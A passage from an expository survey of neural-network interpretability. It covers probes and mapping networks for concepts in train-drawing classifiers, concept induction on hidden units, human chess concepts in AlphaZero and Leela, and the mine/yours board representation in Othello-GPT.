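Once mapping networks have extracted the concepts from an image, a reasoning program can use the ontology to justify the classifier's output. One drawing shows a train that the second classifier correctly assigned to type B. From the axioms alone, a reasoner could conclude only that it was a passenger train or a long freight train. The mapping networks then added to the ABox that the train is long, is a freight train, and is not a passenger train. The justification is that a train that is both long and a freight train is a long freight train, and every long freight train is of type B.

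Formally, a justification is a minimal set of axioms and facts that entails the output, meaning that the entailment fails if any item is removed. The fact that the train is not a passenger train is left out because the proof works without it. An output can have several justifications, for example if a train is both a passenger train and a long freight train.

de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite looked for justifications for 1,000 images of the relevant type with each classifier. They counted a justification as correct if the mapping networks had been right about every concept in it:

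| Classifier | All justifications correct | Some correct | None correct | No justification found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85.5% | 14.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| B | 94.2% | 2.1% | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| C | 90.6% | 8.9% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

These are good results, but the conditions were favourable. The same people designed the ontology and chose which concepts to extract, and the rules that define the types are exact. With real photographs and an ontology designed by someone else, the extracted facts could more easily contradict each other or be too few to prove anything. The scores also measure whether the justification is true of the train, not whether the classifier used that reasoning to reach its answer.

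### Does the network hold the concept, or does the probe learn it?

A mapping network learns from labelled examples, so it might learn a concept that the classifier does not have. Hewitt and Liang designed their random word labels, which they call control tasks, to detect this problem. They point out that if a representation preserves all the information in the input, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it.

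Some of their results are reassuring about mapping networks. When they shrank a probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, its accuracy on real parts of speech barely changed, but its accuracy on random labels fell from 92.8% to 80.6%. Training on fewer examples also made part-of-speech probes more selective. Mapping networks also have small hidden layers, with at most 10 units each, and learn from only 800 images. However, they take about 10,500 inputs, so even the single-neuron version has about 13 weights per training image, which is ample room for memorising.

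De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite did not run a control task, and random labels would be less informative for their drawings than for words. Memorising a word's label can help with the test because the same words recur in training and test sentences, but memorising the training drawings would not help because each test drawing is new.

The failure with open-roof cars shows that mapping networks cannot learn just any visible property from these activations, but open roofs may simply be hard to see in the drawings. Comparing the same concept between classifiers for which it is relevant and irrelevant is a better control. "Has a reinforced car" was easier to extract from the type A classifier, for which it is relevant, than from the other two, and "rural train" was easier to extract from the type C classifier. Each comparison uses the same concept and kind of probe, so the difference must come from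 what the classifiers learned.

Relevant concepts are correlated with the classifier's output, which complicates the interpretation of probe accuracy. Suppose that half the test images for "empty train" show empty trains, and that a fifth of the rest show war trains. Both kinds are of type A. A probe that only repeated the output of a perfect type A classifier would be right about all the empty trains and four-fifths of the others, for an accuracy of 90%. High accuracy on a relevant concept could therefore mean little more than that the classifier classifies accurately.

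The justifications provide some evidence against this explanation. All 1,000 images for classifier A showed type A trains, so a probe that merely repeated the output would give the same answer for war trains and empty trains. Yet the justifications were entirely correct for 85.5% of the images. The probes must have used something more specific than the output, though it could still be a simpler visual cue, such as whether the wagons contain any shapes.

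Control tasks are still used, for example in *Refit the Probe* (2026), which compares probes on small networks trained on tasks such as tracking nested brackets. The probes' accuracy was almost always close to 100% with the real labels, but no better than a simple baseline when the labels were shuffled between sequences.

Researchers disagree about how to interpret the control score. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports 74.48% accuracy on random word labels for a method that identifies parts of speech by prompting a language model. This method would be the worst of the probes compared if judged by selectivity, although another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come entirely from the probe. A representation that makes each word easy to identify also makes it easy to learn an arbitrary label for that word.

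*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead proposes measuring how compactly the labels can be encoded using the representation. Labels that a probe can learn from few examples have a short code, so this measure reflects both the effort of learning and the final accuracy. The comparison with networks trained from scratch was a rough version of the same idea.

### Justifications and the network's own reasoning

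Even if a classifier represents every concept in a justification, it may have reached its output in another way. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite acknowledge this and describe their justifications as plausible accounts of how the network might have reached its result. They compare these accounts to the reasons people give when asked to explain a choice they made without much thought.

They also compare ontologies to coordinate systems. Cartesian coordinates locate a point by its horizontal and vertical distances from an origin, while polar coordinates use a distance and an angle. Someone can understand a geometric fact without knowing either system, then learn one and use it to explain the fact. Explanations in the two systems would differ, and perhaps neither would reflect how the person originally understood the fact, but both would make sense.

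The analogy supports the idea that an explanation can be useful without reproducing the original thinking. But Cartesian and polar coordinates can be converted into each other exactly, so choosing one loses no information. Nobody has shown that the train ontology and the classifiers' representations can be converted this way. The mapping networks go in only one direction, and they make errors. Editing the activations would be a more informative test. If an edit made "freight train" false, the type B classifier should change its answer for long freight trains but not for passenger trains. The 2021 experiment did not include such a test.

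Later work has tried to connect the logic more closely to the network. *Looking Inside the Black-Box* (Ferreira, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) uses mapping networks to extract concepts, but learns the rules that connect them to the classifier's output instead of taking the rules from a finished ontology. The learned rules can therefore differ from the official definition of a type if the classifier has learned something else. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) uses concept directions to build two kinds of explanation. Roughly, an abductive explanation is a smallest set of conditions that guarantees an output, and a contrastive explanation is a smallest set whose change would alter it. Both kinds describe what the model would do, unlike the train justifications, which show what follows from the ontology.

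*RevelioNN*, by Agafonov and Ponomarev, presents a software library that makes mapping networks easier to use. It can extract all the relevant concepts with a single mapping network and rank the justifications by probability. They applied it to photographs of pizzas, with a classifier for "meat or vegetables". If the mapping network does not detect a concept, the library treats the concept's opposite as detected. So if the network misses a slice of bacon, the library concludes that there is no bacon and can use that conclusion in a proof.

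### Searching an ontology for a description of a unit

Concept induction starts with a unit and searches an ontology for a description of what activates it, whereas a mapping network starts with a concept and looks for activations that predict it. Pascal Hitzler's group at Kansas State University has developed concept induction for hidden units. The method takes a set P of images that activate the unit strongly, a set N of images that activate it weakly or not at all, and an ontology K. It looks for a description E such that K entails E for every image in P and for none in N. If no description separates the sets perfectly, it ranks the candidates by coverage, the share of images in P and N that they classify correctly.

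*On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2024) applied concept induction to the 64 units of a fully connected layer in a ResNet50V2 that classified ten kinds of scene. The ontology was a hierarchy of about 2 million classes from Wikipedia. For each unit, P contained the images that produced at least 80% of its maximum activation, and N those that produced at most 20%. The search could use only the objects that people had already labelled in the images and the classes above those objects in the hierarchy, which left far fewer than 2 million concepts to choose from.

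For one unit, the best description was "crosswalk". To test it on new images, the researchers searched Google Images for crosswalks, and 165 of the 186 results (88.7%) activated the unit. The unit was also activated by 28.9% of the images they had found using other units' labels. They confirmed a label if at least 80% of its own images activated the unit, regardless of how many other images did. After a further statistical test, 19 distinct labels remained from concept induction, compared with 12 from GPT-4, which was given the same kind of object labels, and 5 from CLIP-Dissect, which compares images with a list of common English words.

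The 28.9% is a serious problem for inferring a concept from a unit's activation. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 street photographs show a crosswalk. At these rates, about 44 of them would activate the unit, but so would about 275 of the others, so only about one activation in seven would indicate a crosswalk. In *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2026) address the problem by giving each label an error margin, which estimates the probability that an image shows the concept if it activates the unit. They suggest that information is probably distributed over groups of units, so false alarms from single units are to be expected. They also report that people found GPT-4's concepts easier to understand than those from the logical search, and explanations written by humans better still.

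Hitzler's group has since extended the work to other data. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) repeats the analysis on SUN2012, another large collection of scenes, and again finds robust associations between units and concepts. Das, Dalal and Hitzler study text instead of images in *Hidden Neuron Activation Analysis on Labeled Text Data*.

*Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about depth. The study applied concept induction at three depths in four image classifiers, using small patches, mostly of background, from plant and farm photographs. Its ontology contained ranges of measurements such as edge strength or texture coarseness. A description of a unit passed if images that fit it activated the unit significantly more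 than other images did, and the difference was at least medium-sized. On average, 40.2% of the tested unit-description pairs passed in the middle layers, 26.9% in somewhat later layers and 12.0% in the deepest.

The match became worse with depth. This is consistent with the claim that later layers are more abstract, because the ontology described edges and textures, which we would expect earlier layers to represent, and had no concepts such as "leaf" or "tractor". In Network Dissection, too, colour detectors became less common in later layers as object detectors became more common.

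The size of the decline is uncertain because the researchers did not test the same measurements at every layer. They asked Claude, a language model, which ones suited each layer, so they tested edge measurements and one of the most successful texture measurements only in the middle layers. Tamura texture, a group of measurements that includes coarseness and contrast, allows a fairer comparison because they tested it at all three depths. Its rate fell from 55.2% to 46.6% and then to 33.6%, much less steeply than the overall rate.

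## AlphaZero and the concepts of human chess

The networks in the earlier tests learned mostly from photographs that people had chosen or trains they had designed, usually with human labels, so a match with human concepts might partly reflect those choices. DeepMind's program AlphaZero started from random weights and learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human chess concepts in its network and found many.

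AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search program. The network takes a position, along with the positions that led to it, and returns a probability for each possible move and an estimate, between −1 and 1, of the game's result. The search uses the network to explore possible continuations and shifts the probabilities towards moves that turn out well. In training, the network learns to predict the search's probabilities and the results of the games. McGrath and colleagues studied the network without the search. Its main body is a stack of 20 blocks, each of which adds its output to the activations it receives. They compared versions of the network from different points in a million steps of training.

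### Concepts from a chess engine

In this study, a concept is any function that assigns a number to a chess position. "Bishop pair", for example, is 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), a fuller version of the paper, uses 93 concepts from the chess engine Stockfish 8 and 116 that the researchers programmed.

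*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) explains that Stockfish's developers wrote its evaluation function by hand until 2020, when version 12 made a small neural network the main evaluation. Version 8 therefore encodes what its programmers thought mattered in a position. Its "material" term adds up the values of the pieces. "King safety" depends on factors such as enemy attacks near the king and the pawns that shelter it, and "threats" depends on which pieces are open to attack. The total score combines all the terms.

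A program computes the concepts, so it can label any number of positions without disagreement between annotators. But a grandmaster may judge king safety differently from Stockfish's formula, and the probes test only for a match with the formula.

### What, when and where

McGrath and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each concept, at every block and at many points in training. Each probe learned from up to 100,000 positions from human games, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero, and they tested it on 30,000 others. For yes-or-no concepts, the score is the probe's accuracy, rescaled so that guessing gives 0 and an accuracy of 90% gives 0.8. For the other concepts, it is

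r² = 1 − Σ(c − g)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

where c is the concept's true value for a position, g is the probe's prediction and c̄ is the average value. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0.

They drew the scores for each concept as a surface, which they call a what–when–where plot. One horizontal axis is the training step, the other is the block, and the height is the score. The edges at block 0, which is the raw input, and step 0, which is an untrained network, are baselines. If the surface rises above both edges, training has made the concept easier to read. Probes trained on random labels scored zero everywhere, but this is not very informative because the test positions are new, as with the train drawings.

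Many of the plots have a similar shape. Scores are low at both edges and stay low throughout the network until about 32,000 steps, or 3% of training. After that, they rise steeply with depth over roughly the first ten blocks, then level off. By step 64,000, r² for Stockfish's total score was above 0.75 after ten blocks.

Piece counts are an exception because a probe can compute them from the raw input, so a high score for a piece count is no evidence that AlphaZero has learned anything. The input has a separate 8 by 8 grid for each kind of piece, with a 1 on every square where that piece stands, and adding up the pawn grid gives the number of pawns.

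Some of the more complex concepts also depart from the usual shape:

| Concept | How readable it is from the network | Its weight in predicting AlphaZero's estimate of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Material | After 100,000 steps, becomes harder to read from later blocks | Clearly above zero by step 2,000 |
| King safety | Rises sharply around step 32,000 | Clear only after step 8,000, large from about 32,000 |
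| Threats | Rises, then falls as AlphaZero gets stronger | Clear only after step 8,000, large from about 32,000 |
| Imbalance (the mix of pieces on each side) | Readable from early blocks but not from the last | Small at step 32,000, then back to about zero |
| Opponent can checkmate in one move | Rises through the whole network | Not included |

The decline for material and threats may mean that AlphaZero replaced Stockfish's version of them with a better one, for instance by giving less value to a trapped rook, rather than that it stopped taking them into account. The probe's worst errors on the total score suggest something similar. In 12 of the most extreme cases, the probe predicted a much better score for White than Stockfish gave, and in all 12, White could take Black's queen as part of an exchange. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore this because its search plays exchanges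 out before evaluating the position. AlphaZero's search stops at a fixed depth, possibly halfway through an exchange, so its network has to anticipate the capture. McGrath and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis. If it is right, some of the mismatch comes from how Stockfish divides work between search and evaluation, and has little to do with how people understand chess.

The general pattern also appears in another network. Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, repeated the probing on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project modelled on AlphaZero. They used a version with the same 20-block design and tested eight simple concepts, such as being in check. Their plots closely resembled the originals.

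### Later blocks and the depth hypothesis

The first half of AlphaZero's network supports the layer-order reading of the depth hypothesis. Piece counts are readable from the input, while the total score is most readable after about ten blocks. But the order is not strictly from simple to complex. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) points out that the bishop pair, one of the simplest concepts on the list, is clearest in the middle to late layers and very late in training.

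The second half of the network is harder to interpret, because most scores stop rising there and some fall. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the later blocks either select a move or compute features not on the list. Only the second would fit the idea that abstraction keeps increasing with depth, and the two cannot be distinguished using a fixed list of concepts. The plots also don't show whether networks with more layers match more concepts, since every version of AlphaZero that McGrath and colleagues compared had 20 blocks.

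Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found a steeper decline in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, which probed an 18-layer transformer that plays at grandmaster level without search. The six concepts, such as "knight outposts" and "center control", came from a collection of positions that experts had sorted by strategic theme. The best probes were right about 80–85% of the time in layers 2 to 5, but accuracy typically fell to 50–65% by layer 15. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the deeper layers drift towards "alien representations".

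That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Layer 2 is so close to the input that a probe there may pick up surface features of the positions, such as where the pawns stand. There may also have been too few positions to train the probes well. The most flexible of the three kinds of probe, a small neural network that reads a whole layer at once, had the most information to work with but did worst on every concept, at 57–67% on standard chess, as we would expect if it had too few examples.

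Lomasov and colleagues also tested the probes on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares, to see whether the network still represents the concepts when memorised openings are useless. They describe a drop of 10–20%, but their detailed results show drops of 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points. They attribute the drop to memorisation by the network. It could also come from the probes, which learned a direction for each concept from standard positions only. If the network encodes "knight outpost" along a slightly different direction in Chess960, the standard-position probe will do worse even though the concept is still there. Probes trained on Chess960 alone did little better, but they had only 40 positions per concept.

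### Does the network use these concepts?

To relate the concepts to AlphaZero's output, McGrath and colleagues fitted a weighted sum of six Stockfish terms to the network's estimate of the game's result. The last column of the table above describes the weights. Material and space came first, followed by king safety, threats and mobility. In a second version, which used only the differences in piece counts, after 128,000 training steps the weights approached the values that chess players commonly give the pieces.

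Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, compared versions of AlphaZero by studying games between them before he saw the other results. In his view, the version at 32,000 training steps beat the one at 16,000 because it evaluated material reliably. He thought the main improvement by 64,000 steps was in king safety. These judgments agree well with the order in which the weights grew.

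However, the formula would probably give weight to material for any strong player, because extra pieces help a player win. The formula describes only the network's output, so it cannot show that the network reaches its estimate through the activations that the probes read. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds correlations, not causes.

Other researchers have looked for more direct evidence that a program uses a concept. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022), a study of AlphaZero on the board game Hex, combines probes with boards designed so that the program's moves show whether it acts on a concept. For chess, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* takes the moves that each layer of Leela favours and calculates how they would change Stockfish's terms. This method can measure a layer's preference for moves that make the king safer, whereas a probe could show only that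 king safety is readable from that layer.

The checkmate concept in the table requires looking one move ahead, so McGrath and colleagues took its rise through AlphaZero's network as a sign of simple planning. Interventions have since clarified this finding. Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead in Leela, and *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) uses activation patching to investigate it further in a 15-layer version. But *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* argues that Leela's learned preferences can override its look-ahead, so a network can carry out a computation that does not determine its move.

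*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* comes closest to supporting the claim that depth affects how a network uses concepts. It disables parts of a network with fixed weights and finds that deeper attention layers matter more at higher skill levels. This result is about whole layers rather than named concepts, and the paper does not compare networks of different depths.

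### Searching for concepts outside the list

AlphaZero's later blocks may hold concepts that people lack. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for such concepts without using human labels. They began with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero that differed slightly in strength disagreed about the best move.

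For each position, AlphaZero's search produces the line of play it prefers and others that it rates as worse. Schut and colleagues assumed that some concept explains the preference and looked for a direction v that scores the preferred line higher at every step:

v · z⁺ₜ > v · z⁻ₜ

Here z⁺ₜ is the network's representation after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ is its representation after t moves of a worse line. They also compared the preferred line with worse ones that branch off a few moves later, which leaves fewer directions that satisfy all the conditions. Among those, they chose the one with the smallest sum of absolute weights, so that it involves few units. If the preferred line is meant to avoid something, they reversed the inequality.

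They searched only the final block and a layer near the move output, partly because later layers tend to hold more complex concepts. Since they assumed this claim about layer order, their search cannot confirm it. Their other reason came from comparing 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with as many from grandmasters' games. In the final block, AlphaZero's positions spanned 8,269 independent directions and the human ones 7,857. The difference of about 5% suggests that AlphaZero's games contain something that human games do not, although it doesn't show that the extra directions are concepts.

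Most of the candidates did not survive the next two steps, which tested whether they were teachable and new:

- For teachability, the student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely agreed with the final one about the best move in positions showing the concept. It trained on some of these positions and then faced others. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
- For novelty, Schut and colleagues tried to rebuild each concept's direction from the main directions in AlphaZero's games and, separately, from those in human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction. This removed another 27.1% of what was left.

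Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both tests. Students learned more from a concept's positions than from random positions in AlphaZero's games, which is evidence that the directions pick out something useful. But students trained on the concept's positions also improved more when tested on random positions, so part of the benefit may be that the selected positions are better training material. The novelty test is also limited, because it compares games as AlphaZero's own network represents them, and players may know an idea that rarely appears in their games.

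### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then taught 13 of the concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each player worked on three or four concepts in three phases, with about four puzzles per concept in each phase. They first solved puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

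| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they went from 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12. That looks too small, because an average of 0.85 with this mix of rises and falls implies a standard error of at least 0.3 across the concepts. The gain is still more than twice that, but the evidence is weaker than it would be with a standard error of 0.12. If rises and falls were equally likely, the chance of eight or more rises among the ten concepts that changed would be about 5%.

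More players would make the estimate more precise, but the lack of a control group is a bigger problem. Unlike the experiment with student networks, which compared a concept's positions with random ones, the experiment with grandmasters had no such comparison. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a player might start looking for surprising, slow moves in general and do better on the new puzzles without grasping the particular concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think grandmasters are less prone to it because they look for unobvious moves all the time. A second group of grandmasters who studied unrelated AlphaZero puzzles would have tested that. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, which seems fair because top players can come to agree with AlphaZero more often after brief study, but what they learned is uncertain.

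The concepts are also hard to describe. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first uses the bishop to provoke a pawn move in front of Black's king, then retreats it to that same square. Several moves later, it gives up its queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad trade, and stands better because the pawn move has weakened Black's king. Another puzzle for the same concept involves a different plan, with an unusual pawn sacrifice. Schut and colleagues admit that the connection between the two may not be clear. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles before studying it and two of four afterward.

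The individual ideas in these puzzles, such as provoking a weakness or sacrificing material, are familiar to chess players. The grandmasters were surprised by how AlphaZero combined them and where it applied them. A list of separate concepts could therefore include all of these ideas and still miss what AlphaZero has learned, because the list doesn't specify how the concepts combine.

*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) provides some support for this. It compares two methods of explaining chess moves by how well their explanations generalise to new positions. The first method, which gives a language model the top five of 21 concepts that probes read from Leela, scored 0.051, barely above a baseline of 0.031. The second, which searches for combinations of conditions, scored 0.296. For one knight move from a 1980 game, the probe-based commentary noted that the knight was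 now in the centre, while the other method's explanation combined material, king safety and attacking pressure. The methods also differ in other ways, and the first loses points whenever its commentary is hard to turn into a precise rule, so combining concepts may account for only part of the gap.

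## A network that learned Othello and two descriptions of the board

AlphaZero receives the chess position as part of its input. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) studied a network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves alone, so it would have to work out the position for itself. They looked for a seemingly obvious ontology, in which every square is black, white or empty, but a slightly different description of the same board fit the network much better.

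### A network trained only on moves

Othello is a game for two players on an 8 by 8 board, with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. It starts with four discs in the centre, and Black moves first. A player must place a disc so that one or more of the opponent's discs lie in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The discs in between then flip to the player's colour. A player with no such move misses a turn. A disc can flip many times, so its current colour may not be that of the player who placed it.

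The network, Othello-GPT, is a transformer, the design behind most language models. It has eight layers, and each produces a vector of 512 activations after every move. Each move, such as "D3", is a word in a vocabulary of 60, one for each square except the four in the centre. The network learns to predict the next word. Li and colleagues trained it on 20 million games of random legal moves, so predicting them required no strategy. Nothing in its input indicates that the words stand for squares or which squares are neighbours.

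After training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorising games cannot explain this, because Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that start with C5, one of the four possible first moves, and its error rate was still only 0.02%.

### Black and white, mine and yours

Li and colleagues trained a probe for each square to predict whether it was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong 20.4% of the time at the best layer, not much better than the 26.7% error rate on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes with one hidden layer were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer, compared with about 25% on an untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, but in an essentially nonlinear way.

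Neel Nanda suspected that the nonlinear probes were computing part of the board state themselves. In a blog post, *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda describes a unit that responded to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 on odd-numbered moves, and to the opposite colours on even-numbered ones. In both cases, the player about to move has the disc on E2 and the opponent has the one on D1. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) therefore relabelled the squares as mine, yours or empty in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. A black disc is "mine" when Black is about to move and "yours" when White is. With these labels, linear probes read the board almost perfectly.

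In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) compared the two descriptions at every layer of an eight-layer network. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of the nonlinear probes that Li and colleagues trained on the original labels.

| Layer | Linear probe, black/white/empty | Linear probe, mine/yours/empty | Nonlinear probe, black/white/empty |
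|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.7% | 90.8% | 88.7% |
| 2 | 75.8% | 94.8% | 92.5% |
| 3 | 75.7% | 97.1% | 95.2% |
| 4 | 75.7% | 98.3% | 96.6% |
| 5 | 75.6% | 99.1% | 97.6% |
| 6 | 75.4% | 99.5% | 98.2% |
| 7 | 74.9% | 99.5% | 98.3% |
| 8 | 74.9% | 99.5% | 95.4% |

The 75% accuracy in the first column means that, with the original labels, the linear probes could recover almost nothing about disc colour. Each move fills one more square, so on average about 47% of squares are empty. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 47% + 53%/2 = 73.5% of the time.

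For example, let m be the network's activation along the direction that separates "mine" from "yours" for one square. Suppose m is +1 if the disc there belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. If the disc is black and nobody flips it, m is +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. If the disc is white, these values are reversed. Both colours produce both values equally often, so the colour cannot be determined from m alone.

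Giving the probe access to whose turn it is doesn't help if the probe is linear. Let t be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The disc is black if m and t have the same sign. A linear probe needs numbers a, b and c that make am + bt + c positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two cases with a black disc require

a + b + c > 0 and −a − b + c > 0

and adding these gives c > 0. The two cases with a white disc require

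a − b + c < 0 and −a + b + c < 0

and adding these gives c < 0. No choice of numbers satisfies both. A nonlinear probe can get round this by combining m and t, in effect computing their product, and Nanda thinks that the original probes learned to do so. Linear probes trained only on odd-numbered moves, when it is normally Black's turn, support this explanation. They were almost perfect on those moves, and they worked reasonably well on the even-numbered ones once Nanda swapped the two colours in their output.

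### When the ontology is at fault

Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert between the black/white and mine/yours descriptions, so neither is more correct. But the rules are the same for both players with the colours swapped, so a network that represents discs as mine and yours can use one set of rules for every move instead of the two it would need for black and white. Nanda and colleagues take the episode as a warning against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network.

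Because the linear probes failed, researchers could have concluded that the network didn't represent the discs' colours. They instead drew the wrong conclusion about the form of the representation, because the nonlinear probes succeeded. The same could happen with the mapping networks for the train drawings, some of which were nonlinear. Comparing linear and nonlinear probes on the same labels takes little extra work, and a large gap in accuracy, such as 75% against 98%, suggests that another description might fit better.

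There may sometimes be no right answer to whether a representation is linear. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that computes the gravitational force between two objects and has a unit whose activation is the square of the distance between them. The unit could count as a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's law.

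Someone who tries enough ways of redescribing an ontology may eventually find one that fits by chance. The relabelling of Othello's squares is fairly safe from this objection because the idea came from the behaviour of a unit inside the network, and the new labels allowed a simpler probe to succeed.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, set a baseline for both descriptions by calculating how well a classifier could predict the board from who placed each disc and how long ago, without working out any flips. The classifier was right about 80% of the time with either set of labels. The linear probe for black and white scored 74%, so its accuracy is no evidence that the network keeps track of flips. The linear probe for mine and yours scored 99%, which closes 92% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. A nonlinear probe for black and white closed only 45% of the gap, but Garg trained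 it on less data than Li and colleagues had used.

The new labels are still a plain list of 192 facts, three for each of the 64 squares. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, found that the directions for these facts have a common structure. Their probe learns one vector r for each square and one vector f for each state (mine, yours or empty). It also learns how to turn the network's activations into a matrix B. The score for a square being in a state is then

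score = rᵀ B f

The probe reached 99% accuracy with 52 numbers for each square and two for each state. It used 57.5% as many parameters as the ordinary linear probes, which learn every direction separately. The network therefore seems to represent "D3 is mine" and "D3 is empty" as facts about the same square, and "D3 is mine" and "E6 is mine" as facts of the same kind.

The vectors for the squares also reflect the order of the board's rows and columns. Li and colleagues had found a jumbled version of the grid in probes trained on an untrained network, which makes this less surprising. Some of the pattern may come from correlations between neighbouring squares in the games.

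### Editing the board

To find out whether the network uses its board, Li and colleagues changed its activations until the probe's output showed a different state for one square. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed. The edit reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12. The method worked equally well for boards that no legal game can reach, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Memorised positions can't explain that result, because the training data contained no such boards.

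These edits needed an optimisation procedure that adjusts the activations step by step. Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations at each layer. Errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10 when they changed a disc's colour and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they erased a disc. The success of such a simple edit is good evidence that the network itself gets the state of the board from these directions.

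Li and colleagues edited every layer from a chosen starting point to the end, and starting at the fourth layer worked best. They suggest that earlier layers do not yet represent the board reliably enough to edit, while a later start leaves the network too little computation to act on the change. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) compares the activations that pass through a transformer to scratch paper, where several layers write parts of the board and several layers read them. This would explain why an edit at one layer has some effect but repeated edits work better.

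Hazineh and colleagues edited one layer at a time. They took two possible moves, A and B, from the same position, played B, and changed the layer's activations so that the probe's output was the board that would have followed A. If the network uses that layer's representation of the board, the edit should make its scores for the next move more like its scores after A. This happened mainly in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits at the last two layers had no apparent effect, even though probes there decoded the board with 99.5% accuracy.

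One explanation is that the network has already used the board by then. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) fitted a decision tree to each unit's activation, using a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. The trees worked best in the sixth and seventh layers. In the sixth, they explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 units examined. Many of these units detect patterns that make a particular move legal. For example, a unit might respond when one square is empty, the next square on the diagonal holds an opponent's piece and the one after that holds the player's own.

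Such a pattern is a logical definition in terms of mine, yours and empty, much like the axioms that define the types of train. To test the definitions, Singh and colleagues switched off the units for one pattern that makes a move legal. The move's probability fell by 0.057 on average in positions where that pattern made it legal, and by 0.031 where a different pattern did. The units therefore do some of what their definitions imply, but the effect is not very specific. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the network must also have mechanisms they have not found.

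Separate evidence suggests that other mechanisms operate late in the game. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about move 30, the network often computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the whole board became readable. Few squares are empty by then, and most of them may be legal moves, so simpler cues could be enough. But edits to the network's representation of the board still worked in the second half of the game, reducing errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network seems to use both the board and shortcuts.

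### Networks with one to eight layers

Hazineh and colleagues also trained smaller versions of the network, with one to eight layers and either one or eight attention heads, which gather information from earlier moves. All the versions learned from over 20 million random games. Comparing them is much closer to a controlled test of depth than the comparison of image classifiers in Network Dissection.

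The smallest network, with one layer and one head, predicted a legal move 94.9% of the time, and larger networks reached up to 99.9%. Linear probes could read the board state even from one-layer networks, and probe accuracy at the first layer was similar in networks with one, four and eight layers. But when Hazineh and colleagues edited the board representation in one-layer networks, the predicted moves did not change as expected. The same kind of edit did work in a network with four layers and one head, much as it did in the full-sized network.

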